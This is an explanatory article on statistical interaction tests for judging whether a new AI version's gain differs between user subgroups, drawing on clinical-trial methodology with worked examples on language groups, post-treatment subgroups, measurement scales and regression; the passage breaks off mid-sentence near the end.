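# Testing whether a new AI version's improvement differs between groups of users

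## Why separate results for each subgroup do not answer the question

A test of interaction is a statistical test of whether a change helps some groups of people more than others. Medical researchers use it in clinical trials, for example to see whether a drug works better in women than in men. The same question arises when a developer replaces an AI system with a new version. The new version may complete more tasks on average, but most of the improvement may go to people who write to it in their first language, young people, or programmers, and some users may end up worse off.

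It is a mistake to judge whether the improvement differs between groups of users by testing the new version in each group separately and seeing where it "works", though researchers often do this. Explaining why requires a few terms and one worked example.

### The basic terms

The cleanest kind of comparison uses *random assignment*, in which chance decides which version each user gets. The two conditions are the *arms* of the experiment, and the people in one arm differ from those in the other only by chance, in age, skill, patience and every other characteristic, recorded or not. The *gain* is the new version's average outcome minus the old version's. A *subgroup* is a set of users who share a characteristic that was fixed before they used either version, such as their native language.

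A gain measured on a limited number of users is an estimate, and repeating the experiment with other users would give a somewhat different one. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. It shrinks with the square root of the number of users, so halving it takes four times as many users. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, ranges computed this way would contain the true gain in 95% of repetitions.

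The *p-value* is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true gain were exactly zero. People often misread it as the probability that the result came about by chance. By convention, researchers call a result "significant" when p is below 0.05. *Power* is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a true difference of a stated size. A test with 50% power misses a difference of that size half the time.

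An *interaction* is a difference in gain between subgroups. An *interaction test* tests the hypothesis that the gain is the same in all subgroups.

### Four thousand users

Suppose a developer randomly assigns 4,000 users to the old or new version, with 1,000 users from each of two language groups on each version. The outcome is whether the user completes a task.

| | Old version | New version | Gain (points) | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
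|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 60% | 66% | 6 | 2.2 | 1.8 to 10.2 | 0.005 |
| Non-native speakers | 60% | 62% | 2 | 2.2 | −2.3 to 6.3 | 0.36 |
| Difference in gain | | | 4 | 3.1 | −2.0 to 10.0 | 0.19 |

The first two rows don't show that the new version works only for native speakers, even though the p-value is far below 0.05 for native speakers and far above it for non-native speakers.

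But the headline is about the difference between the groups, and only the third row contains a test of that difference. For a success rate, the squared standard error is the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of users. For native speakers, the squared standard error of the gain is therefore 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 plus 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000, or 0.000464, which gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. For non-native speakers, the squared standard error is 0.000476.

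*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) gives a rule for comparing any two independent estimates from large samples. The standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Here that is √(0.000464 + 0.000476), or about 3.1 points. The difference in gain is 6 − 2 = 4 points. Dividing this by its standard error gives a z of 1.3, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19 in a standard normal table.

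So the data are compatible with no difference between the language groups. They are also compatible with a difference of 10 points, which would matter a great deal, so it would be just as wrong to announce that the new version helps everyone equally. The experiment does support the claim that the new version is better on average. Across all 4,000 users, the gain is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5 (p about 0.009).

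The rule requires the two estimates to come from different people, a condition that is easy to break. Altman and Bland warn against using the rule to compare a subgroup with the whole sample. A developer who compares the non-native speakers' gain with the gain "for all users" breaks the condition, because the non-native speakers are in both estimates.

### What goes wrong when verdicts are compared

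A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and how precisely it was measured. Matthews and Altman (1996), in *Interaction 2*, illustrate this with a trial of steroids given to pregnant women to prevent breathing trouble in their newborns. Among mothers without pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy, the steroid cut the share of affected babies from 14.1% to 7.9% (p = 0.021). Among mothers with pre-eclampsia, the share fell from 27.3% to 21.2% (p = 0.57). The two reductions are nearly identical, at 6.2 and 6.1 percentage points, but the second estimate is less precise because only 66 of the 595 mothers had pre-eclampsia. The larger p-value therefore does not show that the drug fails in pre-eclampsia.

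An AI developer would run into this problem constantly, since minority-language speakers, older users and people with disabilities usually make up small parts of a user base. If the developer compares separate verdicts for each group, the new version will tend to look unhelpful for a small group simply because the group is small.

Even when the groups are the same size, a treatment can have a significant effect in one group and not in the other without good evidence that the effects differ. In a review of hormone replacement therapy that Altman and Bland rework, the treatment reduced the risk of fractures by 33% in trials of women under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in trials of older women (p = 0.22), but comparing the two effects directly gives p = 0.2. Matthews and Altman also describe a study of vitamin D in pregnancy with an even larger contrast between the groups, with p = 0.0006 for bottle-fed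 babies and p = 0.40 for breast-fed ones. The test of the difference gives p = 0.28.

Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, explains that even a large gap between p-values, not just one as small as 0.048 versus 0.052, can be weak evidence of a real difference. A p-value of 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, corresponds to an estimate 1.28 standard errors from zero, and a p-value of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence, corresponds to one 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the two came from identical experiments, the estimates would differ by only 1.1 times the standard error of their difference, so two runs of the same experiment could easily produce both. Gelman and Stern made the same point in an earlier paper, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

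None of this means that the groups are secretly alike whenever the verdicts differ. The verdicts just don't settle it. *Subgroup analysis*, a guide for doctors in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, makes the point with three invented trials that share one pattern, significant in men and not in women. The language example allows the same exercise. Keep the native speakers exactly as they were, with a gain of 6 points and p = 0.005, and change only the other group:

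| Non-native speakers | Their gain (points) | Their p | Difference from native speakers | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 users per arm, 60% to 66% | 6 | 0.16 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 users per arm, 60% to 62% | 2 | 0.36 | 4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 users per arm, 60% to 56% | −4 | 0.07 | 10 | 0.001 |

In every row, the separate tests find a significant result for native speakers but not for non-native speakers. Yet in the top row, the two groups' gains are identical. In the bottom row, the new version may well be harming non-native speakers. The interaction test detects this difference between the groups, but someone reading only the separate results would conclude that the new version has no effect on non-native speakers.

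Significant gains in both subgroups also do not show that the gains are equal. With standard errors of 2.2 points, gains of 15 and 5 points are both significant, and so is the difference between them. Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that the gains are equal either. With the same standard errors, gains of 8 and 1 points have intervals that overlap (3.7 to 12.3 and −3.3 to 5.3), yet the test of their difference gives p of about 0.02.

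### How often the mistake produces a false finding

Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, measured how serious this problem is in practice by using simulations, where the true effects are known. They simulated trials with two equal arms and two equal subgroups, and set the sample size so that each trial had between 50% and 95% power to detect the overall effect. The outcomes were continuous measurements, yes-or-no results like the task success above, and survival times. In one set of simulations, the treatment worked equally well in both subgroups, so any "subgroup effect" was false.

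The interaction test raised a false alarm in 5% of these trials, as expected with a 5% threshold. Separate tests in each subgroup falsely suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of them, depending on whether the treatment had an overall effect. Most often, the false difference was a significant effect in only one subgroup. Brookes and colleagues (2004) report in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* that this pattern alone occurred in 7% to 64% of the trials.

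A treatment that works makes false subgroup findings more common. In the language example, suppose the new version raises success from 60% to 64% in both groups. With 1,000 users per arm in each group, each separate test has about 45% power. The chance that exactly one of the two tests is significant is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or about 50%. About half of such experiments would therefore lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the new version helps only one language group. If the version had no effect in either group, the chance of exactly one significant result would be 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or a little under 10%.

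Brookes and colleagues also simulated trials in which the subgroups truly differed. The interaction test generally found more of these differences than the separate tests, which often suggested the wrong kind of difference. But the interaction test has low power. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size. This is a reason to recruit more users rather than to rely on separate tests.

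Researchers have known about this problem for decades, but many still make the mistake. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals and found 78 that compared two effects correctly and 79 that compared their significance instead. Medicine has had explicit reporting guidelines on this, with mixed results. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* collects earlier reviews in which the share of trials reporting a formal interaction test was 13% in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000–2003 and 27% in 2005–2006. Those reviews sampled different trials, so the changes probably mean little, but all the shares are below half. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* found interaction tests in 17% of 379 large cancer trials that were published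 between 2004 and 2020 and had subgroup results.

### Aspirin and the star signs

The most famous warning about subgroups comes from a heart-attack trial. It involves a different mistake from the one described above, though people often retell it as an example of that one.

*Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks in 417 hospitals. Half were given aspirin for a month and half a placebo. Within five weeks, 9.4% of the aspirin patients had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of the others. This 23% reduction in the odds of death was strong evidence that aspirin helped. The researchers then divided the patients by astrological sign. For those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9%, with a standard error of 13 percentage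 points. For everyone else, it lowered them by 28%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Nobody believes that aspirin's effect depends on star sign, and the researchers included the analysis to make that point. But an interaction test on its own would still have given a significant result. The two effects are 37 points apart and the standard error of the difference is √(13² + 5²), or about 14, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.008. The problem is how the subgroup was chosen. Gemini and Libra are not neighbours in the calendar, and it is hard to see any reason for pairing them except their results. Twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, and a p-value of 0.008 is not very surprising among 66 comparisons.

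In the same trial, aspirin's apparent effect varied about as much by diabetes and by previous heart attack as it did by star sign, and these differences are harder to dismiss because the subgroups are medically plausible. The ISIS-2 group distrusted both findings because of outside evidence. For example, aspirin seemed not to prevent deaths in patients with a previous heart attack, yet it clearly reduced further heart attacks in the same patients (38 among 1,454, against 66 among 1,483), and longer trials had found that it saved lives. The group advised relying more on the overall result than on an outlying subgroup's own data. There is often good reason to expect a drug's effect to be in the same direction in most patients, but anyone who expects the same of a new version of an AI system has to argue for it.

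The interaction test is the right replacement for separate tests, but it only prevents the error of inferring a difference between subgroups from their separate results. The subgroups still have to be chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes.

### Where the data come from

Everything so far assumes that users were assigned at random. Technology companies call such experiments A/B tests, and the arithmetic for the 4,000 users applies to them almost unchanged.

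Many comparisons of AI versions involve no users. Instead, a developer gives both versions the same questions and scores the answers. The two scores for each question tend to rise and fall together, because a hard question is hard for both versions, so the standard error of the gain has to be calculated differently. The groups in these comparisons are *slices*, sets of questions that share some attribute, such as being written in non-native English, rather than subgroups of people. A gain on that slice is evidence about non-native speakers only to the extent that the questions resemble what they would ask and the scoring reflects what they need.

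Other comparisons rely on usage logs, which record what people did with the version they had. These logs cover many real users, but the users either chose their version or had whichever one was current at the time. If the most enthusiastic native speakers switch first, native speakers will seem to gain more from the new version even when it is no better than the old one, and a larger log will only make this false difference look more certain.

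## Choosing the subgroups, the outcome and the scale

Before collecting data, the developer has to choose which users form the subgroups, what outcome to measure, and whether to express the gain as a difference or a ratio. A poor choice can make the gain appear to differ between subgroups when it does not, or reverse the apparent direction of a real difference, and a larger experiment will not correct the error.

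### Characteristics fixed before assignment

A characteristic can define a subgroup only if the version a user gets cannot affect it, as with native language, age and earlier experience with chatbots. The number of messages a user sends during the experiment does not qualify, because people may write more to a version they like.

Suppose 1,000 users get each version. In each arm, 500 users are experts, of whom 80% complete the task, and 500 are novices, of whom 40% do. The new version is no better than the old one for anybody, but it is friendlier, so novices spend more time with it. With the old version, 400 experts and 100 novices become heavy users. With the new version, 400 experts and 300 novices do. An analyst who cannot tell experts from novices, and who splits the users by how much they used the system, gets this table:

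| | Old version | New version | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 360 of 500 (72%) | 440 of 700 (63%) | −9 |
| Light users | 240 of 500 (48%) | 160 of 300 (53%) | +5 |
| All users | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0 |

The new version, which is friendlier, moved 200 novices from the light group to the heavy group. This raised the success rate among light users and lowered it among heavy users, so the new version falsely appears to help light users and harm heavy ones, with an interaction p-value of about 0.001. Random assignment made the two arms comparable overall, but the heavy users in one arm were not comparable to those in the other.

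According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), comparing the arms among people who share a value of a variable measured after treatment starts has no causal meaning in general, unless each person would have had the same value in either arm. In the classic example, survival, a better treatment can keep more weak patients alive, so its survivors may look sicker than those of a worse treatment. A developer who analyses only the users still active after a month can be misled in the same way, because a better version may keep struggling users who would have given up on the old one.

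This problem arises in experiments on chatbots. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. Average daily use was 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The researchers then tested whether the effect of voice depended on daily use. They found that the advantages of voice over text faded with heavier use, and that the neutral voice was linked to less socialising and more problematic use of the chatbot.

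But the assigned chatbot had already affected how long people used it. Someone who talks to an engaging voice for ten minutes a day might have typed for only six, so the ten-minute users in the two arms may be different kinds of people. The finding could still be right, but random assignment does not make these groups comparable. Loneliness at the start of the study would be a safer basis for subgroups. Emotional dependence on the chatbot is more doubtful because the initial level that Fang and colleagues report was measured after a week of use.

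The simplest remedy is to classify users by how much they used the system in the month before the experiment. This changes the question slightly, to whether people who were already heavy users gain more. Some developers will still want to know about the people who *would become* heavy users of the new version. Hazlett, McMurry and Shinkre (2025), in *Post-treatment problems*, show how to put limits on the gain in such a group. Their method starts from an identity:

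overall gain = (share of would-be heavy users × their gain) + (share of would-be light users × their gain)

In the example, 70% of users in the new version's arm are heavy users and 30% are light users, and the overall gain is zero. If the developer can justify assuming that the new version changes success among would-be light users by at most 2 points in either direction, the gain among would-be heavy users lies between −0.9 and +0.9 points (2 × 0.3 / 0.7), before allowing for sampling error. Without any such assumption the limits are very wide, because we can't identify the 700 users of the old version who would have been heavy users of the new one. They could include all 600 of the old version's successes or as few as 300, so the gain could be anywhere from −23 to +20 points. Both ranges include the true value of zero, while the naive table gives −9.

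A characteristic recorded after the treatment begins can still define subgroups if the treatment could not have affected it, as Hazlett and colleagues point out. For example, an exit survey can ask for a user's native language, because using a chatbot doesn't change it. But if frustrated users of the old version don't answer the survey, the analysis loses them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes dropping people with missing demographic data as a common way to condition on a post-treatment variable by accident. Asking at sign-up avoids this problem. Subgroups can also be based on past success with the old version, provided the score used to form them is not also used to calculate the gain.

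### Writing the hypothesis down

Many characteristics pass this test, so a developer who looks at the results first can always find one that seems to matter, as the star signs in the aspirin trial showed. The standard protection is to write down the hypothesis beforehand. For the language example, it might read:

> Among randomly assigned users, the gain in the share who complete the task within one week will be larger, in percentage points, for people who gave English as their native language at sign-up than for everyone else, because most of the new training data is in English.

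This sentence fixes the groups and how to identify them, the outcome and its deadline, the scale, the expected direction and the reason for expecting it, so the developer can't choose any of them after seeing the results. *Subgroup analysis in clinical trials* (Cook, Gebski and Keech, 2004) includes the direction in its checklist for judging subgroup claims. The checklist also covers whether earlier data or biology prompted the hypothesis and whether the trial had enough power to test it.

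The predicted direction matters because people are good at explaining results once they know them. Cook and colleagues mention published reports that diabetes is more common in boys born in October and that lung cancer is more common in people born in March, both with biological explanations. A developer who predicted a larger gain for native speakers and finds a larger gain for non-native speakers has learned something, but cannot count the result as support for the prediction.

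The hypothesis has to be independent of the trial's results, but it can be formed after the trial has begun. In the BARI trial, which compared bypass surgery with angioplasty for diseased heart arteries, the investigators decided partway through to examine patients with diabetes. They did so because of findings in other studies, and without knowing their own interim results. Deaths among patients with diabetes were nearly twice as common after angioplasty as after bypass surgery (p = 0.003), and other studies supported the finding.

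The outcome should measure the same thing in both arms and in every subgroup. Fang and colleagues, for example, measured use in minutes instead of messages, because people who type and people who talk exchange messages at different rates. Counting a conversation as a success when the user asks no follow-up question could fail this requirement, because a confident native speaker may stop after getting a good answer, while someone struggling with the language may stop because they have given up. A difference in measured gain between these groups could then reflect their different reasons for stopping, even if the new version helped both equally.

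Medical researchers have a common standard for reporting these choices, called CONSORT, which many journals endorse. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, set out what the current 30-item checklist requires. On subgroups, they ask researchers to report:

- which subgroups they examined, how they defined them and why;
- how many subgroup analyses they had planned in advance, and which ones they added after looking at the data;
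- the estimated difference in effect between subgroups with a confidence interval, and not only a p-value;
- any correction for multiple analyses, or the fact that they made none.

Under these rules, the developer in the language example would have to report the 4-point difference in gain with its interval, not just "no significant interaction".

Hopewell and colleagues also warn against cutting a continuous characteristic such as age at an arbitrary point, and especially against choosing whichever cut gives a significant result. They prefer modeling how the effect changes with age. Trials often fall well short of these recommendations. In one survey that Hopewell and colleagues cite, 27 surgical trials reported 54 subgroup analyses, of which 91% were unplanned. CONSORT is a reporting standard, so a developer can follow it perfectly and still have chosen a bad subgroup, though following it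 makes the bad choice easier to see.

### What a difference in gain means

Even if the developer has done all this and the interaction test shows clearly that native speakers gain more, the developer cannot conclude that the new version handles non-native English badly. The experiment randomized only which version each user got, so native and non-native speakers may differ in other ways that explain the result.

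Suppose the new version raises success on coding tasks by 10 points for all users and has no effect on other tasks. If 60% of native speakers and 20% of non-native speakers bring coding tasks, native speakers gain 6 points overall and non-native speakers gain 2. These are the same gains as in the original language example, but here they differ only because the groups bring different tasks. A developer who responded by training the system on more non-native English would not be addressing that cause.

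VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, distinguishes two ideas. *Effect modification* means that a treatment's effect differs between groups defined by a second characteristic. *Interaction*, in VanderWeele's strict sense, means that the treatment's effect would change if someone also changed that characteristic. In one of the paper's examples, a gene affects both how well a drug works and hair colour. The drug's effect therefore differs by hair colour, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change it. Most researchers use "interaction" for both ideas, and the usual interaction test in a randomised trial tests for effect modification.

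Equal gains also do not prove that a characteristic is irrelevant to how the treatment works. VanderWeele describes a trial of a weight-loss drug that would take off 12 units of weight if all the children exercised and 7 if none did. But the children who exercise also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug. The drug takes off 10 units both in children who happen to exercise and in those who don't.

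Which idea matters depends on the decision. If the developer wants to know who benefits from the new version, it needs only to measure effect modification, not explain it. Adjusting for the type of task would be a mistake here. The two language groups gain equally on coding tasks and neither gains on other tasks, so the adjusted analysis would hide the fact that non-native speakers as a group get a third of the benefit. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of how researchers study such differences, likewise treats the other ways in which groups differ as part of effect modification, and therefore as something not to adjust for.

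The adjusted comparison becomes useful if the developer wants to know what to fix. VanderWeele notes that a causal interpretation requires controlling for whatever affects both group membership and the outcome, and randomly assigning the version does not do that. Sometimes the developer can randomise the second factor as well. A developer cannot assign users a native language, but can randomly give some of them a tool that rewrites their prompts in fluent English. If the tool increases the gain from the new version, fluency is probably part of the explanation.

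### The same results on four scales

In the language example, both groups started at 60%. Real groups usually start at different success rates, and then the answer can depend on how the developer measures the gain. Suppose the new version raises success from 50% to 60% among novices and from 90% to 94% among experts.

| Measure of gain | Novices (50% to 60%) | Experts (90% to 94%) | Who gains more? |
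|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rates | 10 points | 4 points | Novices |
| Ratio of success rates | 1.20 | 1.04 | Novices |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 40% | Experts |
| Odds ratio | 1.50 | 1.74 | Experts |

The *odds* of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the odds ratio is the new version's odds divided by the old version's. For novices, the odds rise from 50/50 to 60/40, or from 1 to 1.5, which is an odds ratio of 1.5. For experts, they rise from 90/10 to 94/6, or from 9 to 15.7, which is an odds ratio of 1.74. The novices' failure rate falls by a fifth, from 50% to 40%, and the experts' falls by two fifths, from 10% to 6%.

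Collecting more data will not resolve the disagreement between the two scales. With 1,000 users per arm in each group, the interaction test gives p of about 0.02 for the difference in points and 0.44 for the odds ratios. With 10,000, both tests are significant, but in opposite directions.

The reason is that "the gain is the same in both groups" is a different hypothesis on each scale. To match the novices' gain in points, the experts would have to reach 100%. Matching the novices' odds ratio would take only 93.1%, and matching their share of errors removed would take 92%. Matching their ratio of success rates would take 108%, which is impossible. The experts' actual 94% is therefore a smaller gain than the novices' in points and in the ratio of success rates, but a larger one in odds ratio and share of errors removed. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states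 the general rule that if both the treatment and the characteristic affect the outcome, the effect must differ between groups on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. Some interaction is therefore to be expected between groups that start at different levels, and a developer who reports one has to say on which scale it was found.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

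Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described this problem in memory experiments where people forget more under one condition than another, as measured by the share of correct answers. Researchers care about that share mainly because it reflects something they cannot see, such as the quality of the stored information. If equal steps in quality do not produce equal steps in the share of correct answers, a difference in forgetting on one scale may vanish or reverse on the other.

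*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example credited to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, so the same journeys show no interaction when measured by speed and a large one when measured by time.

An interaction is *removable* if it disappears under some change of scale that keeps all the results in the same order. Loftus showed that, with two groups and two conditions, the only interactions that are not removable are crossovers, in which the order of the results changes. Either the new version is better for one group and worse for the other, or one group starts level with or behind the other and ends up ahead. If novices go from 50% to 70% while experts go from 60% to 62%, the novices' range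 contains the experts' range, so the novices' improvement is larger on any scale that preserves order. The same is true of the gains in the language example, from 60% to 66% and from 60% to 62%. The difference between the gains from 50% to 60% and from 90% to 94% is removable because the two ranges do not overlap.

This protection applies to the true rates. Estimated rates can cross by chance, so a crossover in the data still needs a test.

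*Ceiling effects* are the most familiar form of the problem. A group that starts at 90% cannot gain more than 10 points, so as a system approaches perfect scores, the groups it already served well must show smaller gains in points. Wagenmakers and colleagues treat ceilings as only one example of a wider problem with scales, which also arises in the middle of the range. They found that experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of removable interactions 33 years after Loftus's paper.

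The meaning of a small gain near the ceiling depends on why the group's success rate was already high. If experts really complete 90% of the tasks they bring, the new version can do little more for them, and a gain of 4 points accurately describes their benefit. If they score 90% because the developer set easy test tasks, the new version may help them a great deal on harder work that the test leaves out. Changing the scale can't recover that information, so the developer needs harder tasks. The developer can easily find this out by checking each group's success rate with the old version before the experiment starts.

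### Points or ratios

Loftus's argument is strongest when the score is a proxy for something else, as when a developer uses accuracy on test questions to measure a model's ability. It is weaker when people care about the outcome itself. For example, a developer can directly count how many users got the form they needed filled in.

The main argument for the additive scale, which measures gains in percentage points, is that it shows where the new version would help the most people. Suppose the new version is expensive and the developer can offer it to only 1,000 more people. Giving it to novices produces 100 additional successes, and giving it to experts produces 40. The odds ratio favours the experts, so a developer who followed it would help 60 fewer people. VanderWeele also uses differences in risk, calling this scale arguably the most important for public health. Ratios can also mislead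 readers. Hopewell and colleagues report that both clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative risk.

The main argument for ratios is that they are better for predicting the effect in new groups. A difference in points depends heavily on where a group starts, so Hopewell and colleagues consider it less likely than a relative risk to carry over to other populations. If the new version removes about a fifth of errors in every group tested so far, a developer can reasonably guess that a 30% error rate in a new group would fall to about 24%. A gain of 10 points doesn't support such a guess, and it is impossible for a group that already succeeds 95% of the time. But someone who chooses ratios still has to choose between successes and errors, which gave opposite answers in the table. The odds ratio avoids that choice, because counting failures instead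 of successes just gives its reciprocal, but few people can translate it into numbers of users.

Many analysts never choose a scale and simply use their software's default. The usual model for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds. In this model, the interaction is a ratio of odds ratios (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2020, *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*). With odds ratios of 1.74 for experts and 1.50 for novices, the interaction would be 1.74 / 1.50, or 1.16 in favour of the experts. Someone who reads this as "experts benefit more" and gives them priority is basing that choice on a default setting.

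When the decision depends on how many people the new version will help, the plan should name percentage points as the main scale and add a ratio as a secondary result. CONSORT 2025 requires both absolute and relative effects for the main yes-or-no outcomes of a trial. The developer should also publish the success rate of each group with each version. Readers who prefer another scale can then calculate the gain from those four numbers.

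## Computing the test in a randomised trial

With two subgroups, the interaction test needs only one subtraction and one division by a standard error, as in the language example with 4,000 users. Most analysts instead run a regression, which gives the same answer and can also handle more subgroups, background information about the users, and users with many sessions.

### The regression

A regression fits an equation that predicts an outcome from other variables. For an interaction test, the equation contains the version, the subgroup and the product of the two. In the language example it is:

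success rate = a + b × new + c × native + d × (new × native)

*New* is 1 for users of the new version and 0 for users of the old one, and *native* is 1 for native speakers and 0 for everyone else. The product is therefore 1 only for native speakers who got the new version. The four combinations give the four success rates:

| | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-native speakers | a = 60% | a + b = 62% | b = 2 points |
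| Native speakers | a + c = 60% | a + b + c + d = 66% | b + d = 6 points |

The difference in gain is (b + d) − b = d, so the interaction test is a test of whether d is zero. Yes-or-no outcomes vary more when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near 100%, so the analyst should use "robust" standard errors, which allow for unequal variation. This gives the same standard error (3.1 points) and p-value (0.19) as the hand calculation.

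The coefficient b is the gain for whichever group the analyst coded as 0, but it is often misread as the overall gain. Henderson, Louis and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian analysis of heterogeneous treatment effects for patient-centered outcomes research*, analyse a trial of the drug enalapril in 2,569 patients with heart failure. Overall, the drug clearly reduced deaths and hospital admissions, with an effect more than five times its standard error. But in a regression that also contains products of treatment with age, sex and heart function, the coefficient for treatment has a p-value of 0.21. That coefficient describes only women aged 65 or under with the weakest hearts, the categories coded as 0.

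Leaving out the subgroup's own term, c, is also a mistake, because the equation then forces both groups to have the same success rate with the old version. Suppose equal numbers of novices and experts, with novices going from 50% to 60% and experts from 90% to 94%. Without c, the regression gives both groups a starting rate of 70%, so novices appear to lose 10 points and experts appear to gain 24. The product's coefficient is then 34 points in favour of experts, although novices actually gain 6 points more than experts.

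### More than two subgroups

Suppose the developer records occupation at sign-up and randomly assigns 1,000 users from each of four occupational groups to each version. Each group's gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the average gain is 2.5 points.

| | Gain (points) | Distance from average | Squared distance ÷ squared standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
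| Students | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Office workers | 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Retired people | −4 | −6.5 | 8.7 |
| Total | | | 14.3 |

The total is the *heterogeneity statistic*, Q. When the standard errors differ, the average weights each group by one divided by its squared standard error. An *omnibus test* uses Q to test whether all four gains are equal. Four gains have three independent differences between them, so the test has three *degrees of freedom*; K subgroups give K − 1. If the gains were equal, Q would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, averaging about 3 and exceeding 7.8 in only 5% of experiments. A value of 14.3 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

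In a regression, the analyst picks one group as the baseline and adds a product term for each of the other three. The omnibus test then tests jointly whether all three coefficients are zero. A *Wald test* calculates this from the estimated coefficients, their standard errors and the correlations between them. A *likelihood-ratio test* measures how much better the regression fits with the three product terms than without them. Both tests have three degrees of freedom, as Q does, and in large experiments all three methods give nearly the same answer.

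Testing the three coefficients one at a time is no substitute for the omnibus test, because the coefficients depend on which group is the baseline. With programmers as the baseline, the coefficient for retired people is −11 points, about 3.5 times its standard error of 3.1. With office workers as the baseline, the coefficients are 5, 3 and −6 points, and none has a p-value below 0.05. The omnibus test gives a p-value of 0.003 with either baseline.

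An omnibus test can also cover several characteristics at once. In the enalapril trial, Henderson and colleagues tested age (two groups), sex (two groups) and heart function (three groups) together, which takes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, and found p = 0.018. One reason to test them together is that characteristics overlap, so a difference between women and men may reflect something else, such as body weight.

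A significant omnibus test doesn't show which groups differ or by how much. Adding groups that don't differ also makes the test less likely to detect those that do.

### Background information about the users

Adjusting for past success or experience makes the estimates more precise, but it isn't needed to remove bias because random assignment already makes the arms comparable. If a user's success rate in the month before the experiment explains 30% of the variation in the outcome, adding it to the regression multiplies the standard error by √0.7. In the language example, the standard error of the difference in gain would fall from 3.1 points to 2.6, and the same 4-point difference would have a p-value of 0.12 instead of 0.19. Without the adjustment, the experiment would need 43% more users to reach the same precision.

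As with subgroups, the plan should name these variables in advance, and the version must not be able to affect them.

Adding past success to the regression leaves the meaning of d unchanged. If the regression also includes the product of past success and version, d compares the gains of native and non-native speakers who had the same past success, so it no longer measures the whole difference in gain. In logistic regression, though, adding a variable that predicts success changes the odds ratios, even when the arms are perfectly balanced.

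### Users with many sessions

A log of 40,000 sessions from 4,000 users holds less information than one session each from 40,000 users, because a user who succeeds once is likely to succeed again. Treating every session as independent therefore makes the standard errors too small.

If each user has m sessions, treating the sessions as independent makes the squared standard error too small by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between two sessions of the same user. Suppose the users in the language example have ten sessions each, with a correlation of 0.3. Treating the sessions as independent gives the difference in gain a standard error of about 1.0 point, and a difference of 4 points then has a p-value below 0.0001. The factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the correct standard error is about 1.9 points and the correct p-value is about 0.03.

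Most statistical software can calculate standard errors *clustered by user*, which allow for any pattern of correlation within a user's sessions. The analyst can instead average each user's sessions into one success rate and run the regression on these rates.

A regression on sessions and an average by user can give different gains, because the regression gives more weight to people who use the system more. If the new version encourages struggling novices to come back, their extra sessions will pull down its success rate even though nobody does worse. Averaging by user avoids this, provided every user has at least one session. An omnibus test with clustered standard errors should be a Wald test, because the ordinary likelihood-ratio test assumes independent sessions.

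### Shuffling the version labels

The p-values so far come from approximations that work well in large samples. When a subgroup has only a few dozen users, some analysts prefer a *permutation test*. They shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the users, recalculate the difference in gain, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the one observed in the trial.

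But simply shuffling the version labels tests the wrong hypothesis. It keeps each user's outcome the same when their label changes, which is correct only if the new version makes no difference to anyone. The hypothesis of equal gains allows the new version to be better, as long as the improvement is the same for everyone.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points in each arm, and the new version adds exactly 20 points for every user. After shuffling, each arm mixes two sets of scores centred 20 points apart, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The shuffled differences in gain spread about 40% too widely, so the test will miss real interactions. If the analyst instead compares the whole distribution of scores in the two arms, the test rejects simply because the new version is better.

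Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, solve this by including an overall gain in the hypothesis:

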